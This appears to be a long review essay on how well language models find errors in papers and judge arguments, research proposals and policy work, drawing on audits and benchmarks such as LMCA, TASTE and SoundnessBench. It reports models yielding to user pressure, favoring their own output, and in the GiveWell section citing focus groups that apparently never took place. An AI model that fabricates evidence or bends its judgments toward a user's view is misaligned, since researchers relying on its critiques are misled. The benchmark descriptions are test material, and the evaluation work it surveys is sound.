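*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examines the figures. Durrett reports that the check of 50,000 papers looked for problems such as retractions, copied text and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of only 659 papers, including the 200 most cited, which works out to about 1.3 "major errors" per paper.

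Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few flags on papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper that simulated how the share of heavy elements in a galaxy depends on the galaxy's mass and changes over time. According to the audit, the simulation agreed with observations only because the paper mixed calibrations, the methods for converting measured light into chemical composition.

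Torrey thought that saying the simulation matched the observations was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported the claim and it was not an error. The audit's proposed correction relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because any single calibration is uncertain. Torrey is unlikely to be biased in favor of the 2015 paper, since he is an author of one of the papers that criticize its claim.

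Torrey checked only a few flags, in papers he happened to know, so his results don't give a precision for the others. They do show that a specialist can quickly reject at least one of the audit's most prominent flags. Some of the 872 may well be real errors, but we won't know how many until people check a random sample, as Bianchi and colleagues did.

Weak physics ability is probably not the explanation. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, at under $3 each. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. The astrophysics audit used a different model, but the more important difference is that each of these problems has a verifiable answer, while the question of whether a simulation "matches"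 a set of uncertain observations does not.

### Economics papers whose errors an expert already knew

An audit doesn't show which errors the model missed, so some researchers have tested models on published papers in which the researchers themselves had already found errors. These errors occurred naturally, and the test at least shows whether a model finds them.

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested several models on four economic theory papers with errors that Toda had helped identify or correct. The best known, a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, has more than 2,000 citations. One step in its proof assumes that as the contribution of dividends fades, the interest rate must settle at a certain level. Toda objects that the interest rate could instead grow without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to zero.

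No model found this flaw without help, even when Toda asked directly whether the proof of that proposition was correct.

- Gemini 3.5 Flash called the proof logically sound and kept defending it through four increasingly specific objections. It gave in only when Toda uploaded the published correction.
- Claude Opus 4.8 admitted the gap after a few challenges but could not build a counterexample. When Toda supplied the key formula, it produced one that broke an assumption of the proposition.
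- Refine, a tool that reviews papers for $50 each, at first raised only points that Toda considered nitpicks. After several exchanges in its chat, it conceded the gap and built a counterexample with few hints, though without all the details.
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro first judged the result correct but the proof not fully rigorous. After a single question about the faulty step, it saw the problem. Several prompts later it had a counterexample with a complete proof.

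Toda had switched off ChatGPT's memory and web search. The correction appeared in print only in May 2026, the month of the test. An earlier version had been online since July 2025, so ChatGPT could in principle have seen it in training, but ChatGPT's counterexample differed from the published one.

Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. One result on another paper fits this conclusion poorly. A 1992 proof by Narayana Kocherlakota wrongly assumed that if a sequence of numbers never settles down, it must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. Asked only to check the proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error and gave the counterexample sin(log(*t* + 1)). This sequence swings between −1 and 1 forever, but each swing takes about 23 times as long as the one before, so the steps between terms shrink towards zero. ChatGPT then proved the original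 proposition correctly, and Toda considers its proof more elegant than the published correction.

Toda's prompt named the proposition, which narrowed the search a lot, and ChatGPT may have remembered a correction that had been public since 2023. The result is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT would have found the error in a general review of the paper. It suggests that asking a model to check a specific proposition works much better than asking it to check the whole paper.

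Another limit of the test is that Toda challenged only steps that were wrong, so it doesn't show whether the models would also have conceded if an expert had objected to a sound step. Models often move towards a user's stated opinion, and Gemini began one reply by calling Toda's scepticism "completely justified" before defending the proof again. A model's concession under pressure is therefore weak evidence of an error unless it comes with a valid counterexample, which is strong evidence however hard the user pushed for it.

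*Can AI do replications?* reports a similar test on data analysis and code. A researcher who had found ten problems in a 2021 economics paper about inventors gave models the paper and its code, one problem area at a time, and marked their replies out of ten. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.8 and GPT-5.4 5.9. Refine, which reads the whole paper at once and was not designed for code, averaged 2.3.

Both GPT models got full marks for noticing that the code failed to sort the data by city, so that it subtracted one city's figures from another's. Neither noticed that the paper adjusted twice for the size of inventors' teams, which a reader can see only by comparing the definitions of two variables. Scores also varied between attempts. GPT-5.2 missed a coding error it had previously caught, and GPT-5.4 found it.

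The newest models would probably do better on this test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best recall on a benchmark of errors in policy evaluations rose from about 83% in February 2026 to 99% in July.

Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, said that it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already examined, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). He did not say how serious the problems were or how many of them authors accepted, and Refine's low score here and weak first report on Tirole's paper are reasons to treat the figure cautiously. Several leading economics journals are trying Refine. Toda, who received a Refine report on his own paper during peer review, found it sophisticated but wrong in places.

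### What settles a flag

The main difference between the audits that held up and the one that drew objections is that the former flagged errors with evidence a reader can check without trusting the model, while the latter made judgments about a field.

| The model's objection | What settles it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives 500 steps and the table 1,000 | Reading both passages | Any careful reader |
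| Two different graphs get the same code | Working through the example | Anyone who can follow the definitions |
| A step in a proof does not follow | A proof of the step, or a case where it fails | Someone who knows the mathematics |
| The model in the paper does not produce a "bubble" | Agreement on what the word means | A specialist, and specialists may differ |
| A simulation's match with observations is overstated | Knowing how far the field trusts each measurement | A specialist in that subfield |

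The "bubble" objection concerns another paper in Toda's test, published by Miao and Wang in 2018. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both correctly answered that the paper's model has no bubble in the standard sense. Claude added that reasonable people in the field disagree about whether a broader use of the word is acceptable. The two sides agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether the paper's abstract misleads readers who know the standard definition.

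A reader has to check that a counterexample meets all the theorem's conditions, which Claude's attempt on Tirole's proposition did not. A valid counterexample shows that the statement is false as written, but it may be only an edge case that the author would exclude by adding four words. Also, a wrong step in a proof doesn't make the theorem false. Kocherlakota's proposition was true despite the error in its proof, and Castillo-Ramirez's theorem appears to be true as well.

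Objections about overstatement are harder to check because they depend on a field's conventions. To check the first astrophysics flag, a reader needs to know which calibrations astronomers avoid, how much they expect different ones to disagree, and what they usually mean by a match. A model can get these things wrong and still write a fluent objection, and a reader outside the field can't tell. Such objections can still be useful, because an overstated claim in an abstract can mislead more people than a wrong sign in an appendix.

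### What it costs to check

Producing flags is now very cheap. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so running it on 2,500 papers would have cost at most $1,250. It produced about 11,650 flags. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 970 hours, or 24 working weeks, to check them all.

If checking a reported error takes five minutes, we can use the audits to estimate roughly how much checking it takes to find one error that matters. The five minutes is a guess based on Castillo-Ramirez, who says he can verify a concrete counterexample in "a few minutes", whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

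| Audit | Items to check | Important errors among them | Items per important error | Time per important error at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, 60 checked papers | 316 flags | 86 | 3.7 | 18 minutes |
| MathArena, older papers | 422 papers with a counterexample | 39 | 11 | 54 minutes |
| MathArena, newer papers | 54 papers with a counterexample | 2 | 27 | 2 hours 15 minutes |

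These figures are probably underestimates. Bianchi and colleagues' 60 papers were the ones most likely to contain a serious mistake, MathArena had already removed the counterexamples that failed verification, and many proof errors take longer than five minutes to confirm. Comparing the two MathArena groups still shows that as authors fix more errors before posting, a reader has to go through more trivial findings to reach a serious one, because precision usually falls when flaws are rarer.

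Flags that need a specialist take more work to check. If an expert spent half an hour on each of the 872 astrophysics flags, the total would be 436 hours, or about eleven working weeks, and the work would need experts in many subfields. Durrett reports that experts spotted the mistakes in the audit quickly, but Torrey was reading about papers he already knew. Durrett complains that people ended up spending their time correcting the AI's errors, when the AI was meant to correct theirs.

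The work of checking a model's findings often falls to someone other than the person who ran it. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has long rewarded readers for reporting mistakes in his books. In November 2026 he temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers with language models were sending them faster than he could check them, according to Newsroom America, which notes a similar problem in programs that pay outsiders to find software bugs.

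Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals run an AI check when authors submit a paper and ask referees to examine any concrete objections. Examining only concrete objections would save referees a lot of time. An editor could go further and forward only objections that come with a counterexample or two contradictory passages, but that filter would remove every objection that a claim is stronger than its evidence.

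## Agreement with experts on contested arguments and research proposals

Conceptual questions, such as whether a theory of ethics is right or whether a plan for controlling advanced AI would work, can't be settled as decisively as a counterexample disproves a mathematical claim. Researchers therefore score a model on these questions by how closely it agrees with experts.

### Rating the critique instead of the conclusion

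Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on opposite sides often agree about which arguments matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) build a test on this agreement in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. In their example, Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that our moral intuitions often depend on more than an act's consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. The objection from intuition is more central to Alice's position, though it will always be open to dispute. The objection about infinity is easier to establish conclusively, but it hardly matters if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on these assessments.

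The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The experts give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. The topics include decision theory, ethics, politics and the risks of AI. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version with 560 positions and 1,461 critiques.

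| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements are true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique has no bearing on whether the position is right |
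| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. A product of 0.25 means that the critique should remove a quarter of the confidence of someone who had found the position fully convincing. For example, a position might hold that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would bring about Z, which makes Z 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so its centrality is about a third.

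Cooper and colleagues multiply the ratings for centrality and strength, and never score a model on either alone, because raters often can't tell which claim a critique is attacking. For example, a critique might argue that approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a vital test. Suppose approval voting does fail the test, but the test matters little. One rater might think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting passes every vital test, and give it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another might think it attacks the claim that approval voting passes this particular test, and give it a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. They have the same opinion of the critique, and the product is 0.1 for both.

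The rating guide also assigns a strength of 0 to a complaint that a text "does not justify its claims", with nothing more specific, and to an appeal to what most philosophers think. A good argument keeps its full strength even if it appears with nine bad ones, though the bad ones lower the correctness rating. False alarms therefore lower the overall rating only in part. A perfect refutation in an unclear critique full of errors might still get 0.5.

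### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers have long argued over whether a conclusion about what ought to be can follow from premises that only describe what is. One position in LMCA claims to have managed it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique was that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only a statement about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and anyone can accept it without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything, just as one can report that a child believes in ghosts without believing in them.

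According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do. That is a claim about what we ought to do, so the argument's premises are not purely descriptive. The same three experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. It correctly identified premise 1 as describing a belief, but claimed that the belief's content "smuggles in" the ought, and called this a well-known fallacy. Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought", so a judge that checks only the conclusion can't tell them apart. Cooper and colleagues describe the failure as fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong verdict without much reasoning. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these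 mistakes.

### What extra thinking added in 2025

Cooper and colleagues scored models mainly on how they ranked critiques of the same position. When a model ranks two critiques in the wrong order, the error is the difference between the expert's ratings. The error is 0.7 if the expert rated them 0.9 and 0.2, but only 0.02 if the ratings were 0.45 and 0.43, which is sensible because such a small gap may be noise. GPT-5, the best model in September 2025, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better.

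Thinking longer before answering made little difference. The paper compares ten pairs of models that differ mainly in whether the model reasons at length first. Reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, and every difference was small compared with the uncertainty. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. By contrast, reasoning training helped a great deal in finding the first mistake in a step-by-step solution. The models date from 2025, so the finding may no longer hold.

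### How far the raters agree

Emery Cooper, the project's main rater, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other people gave roughly a third of the 2,140 ratings, so one expert's ratings can be compared with another's.

Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques in the 2025 version. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, with half the weight on the overall rating. Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away. GPT-5 was clearly worse than a second expert at matching Cooper's ratings, but not by a wide margin.

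In a closer test, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, and were told to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The final average includes each rater's own rating, so the experts appear a little closer to it than an equally good outsider would.

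Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset, but it is only one case.

Raters can also disagree because a critique rests on an intuition. One critique targets the view that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom because only interference by other people can. It compares a person born without legs with one whose legs a government removes at birth. Both face the same limits, so it seems odd to say that the person born without legs is free to walk. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Rating it means deciding how compelling the comparison feels, which is close to deciding which side of the debate to take. Cooper and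 colleagues found this a much smaller source of disagreement than differences of interpretation, but add that other raters might have produced different results.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests into one index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% is ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, if one copy of a model gives event A a 30% probability, another copy shouldn't give a 40% probability to A and B both happening. The last 20% is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about what to do when someone can predict your choice.

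According to the benchmark page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. A correlation of 1 means that the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts'. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. A perfect score is possible on the other two tests, so the highest possible index score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or about 91.

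Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of August 10, 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. The other two tests contribute at most 40 points to this score, so the model must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start to saturate in about August 2027. Developers have since released stronger models, so 73.6 probably understates what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

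DTBench's questions have right answers, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, which is already close to the benchmark's limit. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent, so it needs no experts to supply answers. But a model that answered 50% to both questions about A and B would pass without knowing anything about either.

A correlation also misses errors in the overall level of a model's ratings. A model that rated every critique 0.3 too high would have the same correlation with the experts as one that got the level right. In the 2025 data, critiques had an average overall rating of a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower squared error against the experts' ratings than a judge that gave every critique that average. A model that only ranks well can still help an author sort twenty objections, but the index gives little indication of whether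 a model can tell an author how good a single objection is.

Style may also inflate the scores. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by noticing such differences. The raters couldn't see where a critique came from, but they could often guess. A useful control would be to test a judge that sees only a critique's length and style, which would show how well a model can score without following any argument.

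### Writing objections instead of judging them

The index measures how well models judge existing critiques, but an author usually wants a model that can write them. Cooper and colleagues test this by having one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it, using the rating guide and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but they haven't yet added the test to the index. If a judge can be persuaded to give the Aunt Dahlia critique a 0.9, it would reward a critic for writing more like it.

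In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play both parts in a pastime of philosophy students. One player defines a concept, another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first tries to repair the definition. The models started from simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "weed" and "to lie". One definition was "A game is an activity done for fun", and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the evening. The counterexample works because poker is still a game.

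Five people trained in philosophy (the two authors and three graduate students) judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written to its own definitions. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5, judging the same set, accepted 60%. The counts below treat each person's judgment of each counterexample as one case, for a total of 300.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
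| Opus 4.5 accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejects | 12 | 108 |

A human rater agreed with Opus 4.5 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. The model had written all the counterexamples, so a bias toward its own writing may partly explain why it accepted too many.

One disputed counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists in support, but LMCA's rules give no credit for this kind of appeal to authority.

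The human judges didn't agree closely with each other either. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time, and the majority verdict matched the model's 68% of the time. Drucker and Mahowald conclude that good and bad counterexamples really do differ, but that reasonable judges will often disagree about a particular one.

In 50-round chains of the game, played by a mix of three models, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Showing the models the whole history of the game didn't help. Opus 4.5 did better when it played alone, but its share of valid counterexamples also fell, from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% in the later ones. Since Opus 4.5 accepts about twice as many counterexamples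 as people do, the true shares are probably lower.

The prompt required a counterexample in every round. Once a definition has lost its obvious faults, a critic that has to object will mostly raise bad objections, and the repairs then address problems that don't exist. Many of the longer definitions turned into lists of exceptions. Drucker and Mahowald note that they didn't test people under the same rules, so the decline may not be specific to models. Some concepts may also have no short definition, as Wittgenstein thought of "game".

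### Choosing between research proposals

Judging a research proposal involves guessing whether the work will succeed and whether anyone will care, while a critique of an argument can mostly rely on the text itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking them to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in response to 45 questions that might prompt such research. One question was, in effect, why tests of a defence keep giving good results while new attacks keep getting through. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring those for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

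The initial scores were almost useless as an answer key, because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by keeping only revised scores that the researcher felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised agreement on the final set to 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

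Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 92 pairs.

Errors in the answer key can't explain scores this low. As a rough model, suppose each pair has a truly better proposal and researchers err independently and equally often. They would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87% against the key, and a judge who scored 60% would pick the truly better proposal about 64% of the time.

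The small number of pairs is a bigger problem. The margin of error for one model is about ten points either way, so the test can't rank models. If all 19 models had chosen in ways unrelated to the key, the best would still have reached 60% about half the time. Shrinking the margin to five points would take nearly 400 pairs, and more in practice, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten of the existing pairs. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

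Together, those figures imply that Fable 5 got only about 4 of the remaining 18 pairs right, where guessing would give 9. Both proposals in these pairs answered the same question. The researchers' instructions, which the models also received, were not to reward a proposal for how well it answered the question, but the models seem to have done so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A score below chance can therefore come from a consistent preference for something the experts ignore. Swapping the order of the proposals also shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points, although the scores average over both orders.

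Giving the models examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others. Models that had examples often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. That might raise a score, but it wouldn't help with a researcher whose choices the model had never seen.

The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. Without the discussion and the filtering, the researchers, like the models, would barely have beaten chance. When readers raised this, one of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer summary would compare the models with pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals, but argued that a capable reasoning model should get a similar benefit from thinking longer. Each researcher also spent only about six minutes per proposal alone and four in discussion,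 which is very little time for deciding whether months of work would be worthwhile.

### Approving flawed plans

TASTE makes the model choose between two proposals, so it can't show whether the model rates both too highly. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge research plans one at a time, classifying each as coming from a paper that reviewers had given low or high marks for soundness. A model extracted the plans from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference between 2022 and 2026, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments but leaving out the results. Of the 1,099 plans, 458 came from papers with low marks and 641 from papers with high marks.

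With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the flawed plans. With a prompt that told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% but also rejected most of the sound ones. The table gives the percentage of plans that models rejected.

| Model | Flawed plans, ordinary prompt | Sound plans, ordinary prompt | Flawed plans, strict prompt | Sound plans, strict prompt |
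|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0 | 8.2 | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 2.8 | 72.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 3.9 | 89.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 25.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Under the ordinary prompt, Opus 4.6 rejected few plans, but a rejection multiplied the odds that a plan was flawed by about 10. Under the strict prompt, the factor dropped to about 2. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan under the strict prompt, so its verdicts did not help distinguish flawed plans from sound ones. For most models, asking for severity mainly lowered the threshold for objecting and made each objection less reliable, as the longer prompts had done in the code-review experiment.

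The answer key has a weakness, because the conference's reviewers had read the whole papers and may have marked some down for what the results failed to show, which no reader of the plan could have known. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text that the models saw. Measured against these verdicts, the models still approved 64.8% of the flawed plans. Only one researcher judged each plan, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. Ho and colleagues also report that the leniency persisted in further tests, in which they gave a model access to the research literature, checked whether the models might have seen the papers in training, and inserted flaws on purpose. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

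### Grading real work and counting results

Epoch AI has used the more familiar standard of whether a piece of work would be good enough from one of its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

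A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Picking out key findings is close to what LMCA measures as centrality, and a model that does it poorly may raise true objections to the parts of a text that matter least. The study covers one organization's tasks and standards, but its graders assessed whole pieces of work, unlike those in the tests with pairs and ratings.

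Models look much better when experiments decide who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model plans an experiment, a separate program carries it out, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. The program is the same for every model. The best of at least two human experts used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match their result (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

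One of the best models beats experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, while similar models perform close to chance when choosing between proposals in TASTE. Models get feedback from each result in TasteVal but none in TASTE. Developers can also train models more easily on problems that can be scored by experiment than on researchers' opinions. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the difference between the models. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

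*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judges research proposals by what researchers later published rather than by experts' opinions. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, and these were scored on how closely they matched what the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers. Scoring against later papers avoids arguments over ratings, but those papers also reflect fashion and funding, and an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score nothing.

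### Errors that experts share

When experts misjudge a critique, a model that judges it correctly loses points. In theoretical physics, a recalculation could show that the answer key was wrong. Conceptual questions can't be checked this way, so mistakes in their answer keys may go uncorrected.

As a partial safeguard in LMCA, Emery Cooper reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models and could change them. In the test with 52 critiques, a second look reduced the distance between Cooper's ratings and the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077, though seeing the models' ratings seemed to add little to simply looking again. This safeguard doesn't flag mistakes that the expert and the models share, because it relies on disagreement between them.

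Discussion is similarly limited. It can correct a misreading, a common cause of disagreement in both LMCA and TASTE, but it does less about an assumption that both colleagues hold. TASTE's agreement figure compares researchers who never discussed the proposals together, so one persuasive partner is less likely to have raised it, but all ten researchers came from one fellowship program and one research center in the same field. LMCA's four main raters built the dataset together. A panel with a different background would probably agree less with either group, and the disagreements would show which ratings depend on the rater's background.

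## What the evidence implies for criticism of strategic analysis

A strategic analysis recommends a course of action to someone who must decide before all the relevant facts are known. Its author has to guess what rivals will do, what things will cost and how the world will change over the next five or ten years. Examples include a ministry's paper on whether to subsidize an industry and a company's plan to enter a foreign market.

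Strategic analyses are harder to check than most of the texts in the experiments. Experts may disagree about the recommendation itself, so there is no agreed answer to check against. The argument often depends on premises that the author never wrote down, perhaps because they seemed obvious. The outcome is known only years later, if at all, and it is weak evidence about the reasoning because the quality of a decision does not determine how it turns out.

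### Direct tests on grants and policy reports

Few studies directly test how well language models criticize strategic analysis. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the closest test. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly to health programs in poor countries. Between May and September 2025, its researchers had models "red team" their work on six kinds of grant, including bed nets, malaria vaccines and water chlorination, which meant attacking the work to find its weaknesses.

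ChatGPT wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature on each topic. A model then received this summary and GiveWell's own reports, with instructions to draft 20 to 30 critiques, check that none was already in the reports, and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers read the results and picked the ones worth pursuing.

About 85% of the critiques either were based on a misunderstanding of the work or would not have changed its conclusions. GiveWell's researchers kept 17 across the six areas. Six were new to them. They already knew about the other 11, but had left them out of the material they gave the models. Those 11 are good evidence that a model can find real weaknesses, because specialists had reached the same objections independently. The share of known weaknesses that the models found is unclear, because GiveWell did not report how many they missed.

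One of the new critiques was that GiveWell's estimate for treating malnourished children relied on their weight before and after treatment. Programs admit children when they are at their worst, so some would have gained weight anyway. GiveWell agreed that its estimate was probably too high. Another critique was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. The worry was reasonable, but the model supported it with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place.

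Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, including an hour reading critiques. At that rate, the six areas took at least 7.5 hours, or about 26 minutes for each critique worth pursuing and 75 minutes for each new one. GiveWell wrote in a forum post about the experiment that the models did not help filter their own critiques. The method seemed worth the time for topics its staff had studied little, such as syphilis treatment, but not for bed nets, which they knew thoroughly. By December 2025, its staff guessed that about 30% of critiques were relevant, though they had not repeated the test.

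For comparison, people at GiveWell red teamed its four top charities in 2023. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that they found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. The fixes led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made in 2024 and prevented about $20 million in others, out of some $340 million. GiveWell does not expect its AI red teaming to cause major changes like these.

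The experiment has no control group and no sound reports for comparison, and the people who judged the critiques had also done the research. Much strategy also involves an opponent who deliberately adapts to a plan, and GiveWell's grants don't, since mosquitoes evolve resistance to insecticide without knowing what the plan is.

Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at RAND, a US policy institute, tested a narrower skill: whether a model can tell what a report supports, which a critic must do before judging whether the report is right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), they had models sort claims about RAND-style reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separate unsupported assertions from partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The models were right 48% to 54% of the time. Random guessing would score about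 17% if the categories were equally common. The results are preliminary, and the researchers recommend trying newer reasoning models.

The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes that people and AI together look for weaknesses in every US technology policy before the government issues it, but it does not test the idea. No comparable experiment on intelligence assessments or business plans seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from forecasting.

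### The reasoning behind forecasts

A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, so researchers can test whether a model's assessment of the reasoning predicts the forecast's accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or reducing a complex situation to one cause, and a statistical model combined the scores into one.

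The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-scored of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, and the better-scored of two forecasters about 67% of the time. One explanation therefore gives little information about whether its forecast is right, but a season's worth gives a fair amount about the forecaster's accuracy. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones.

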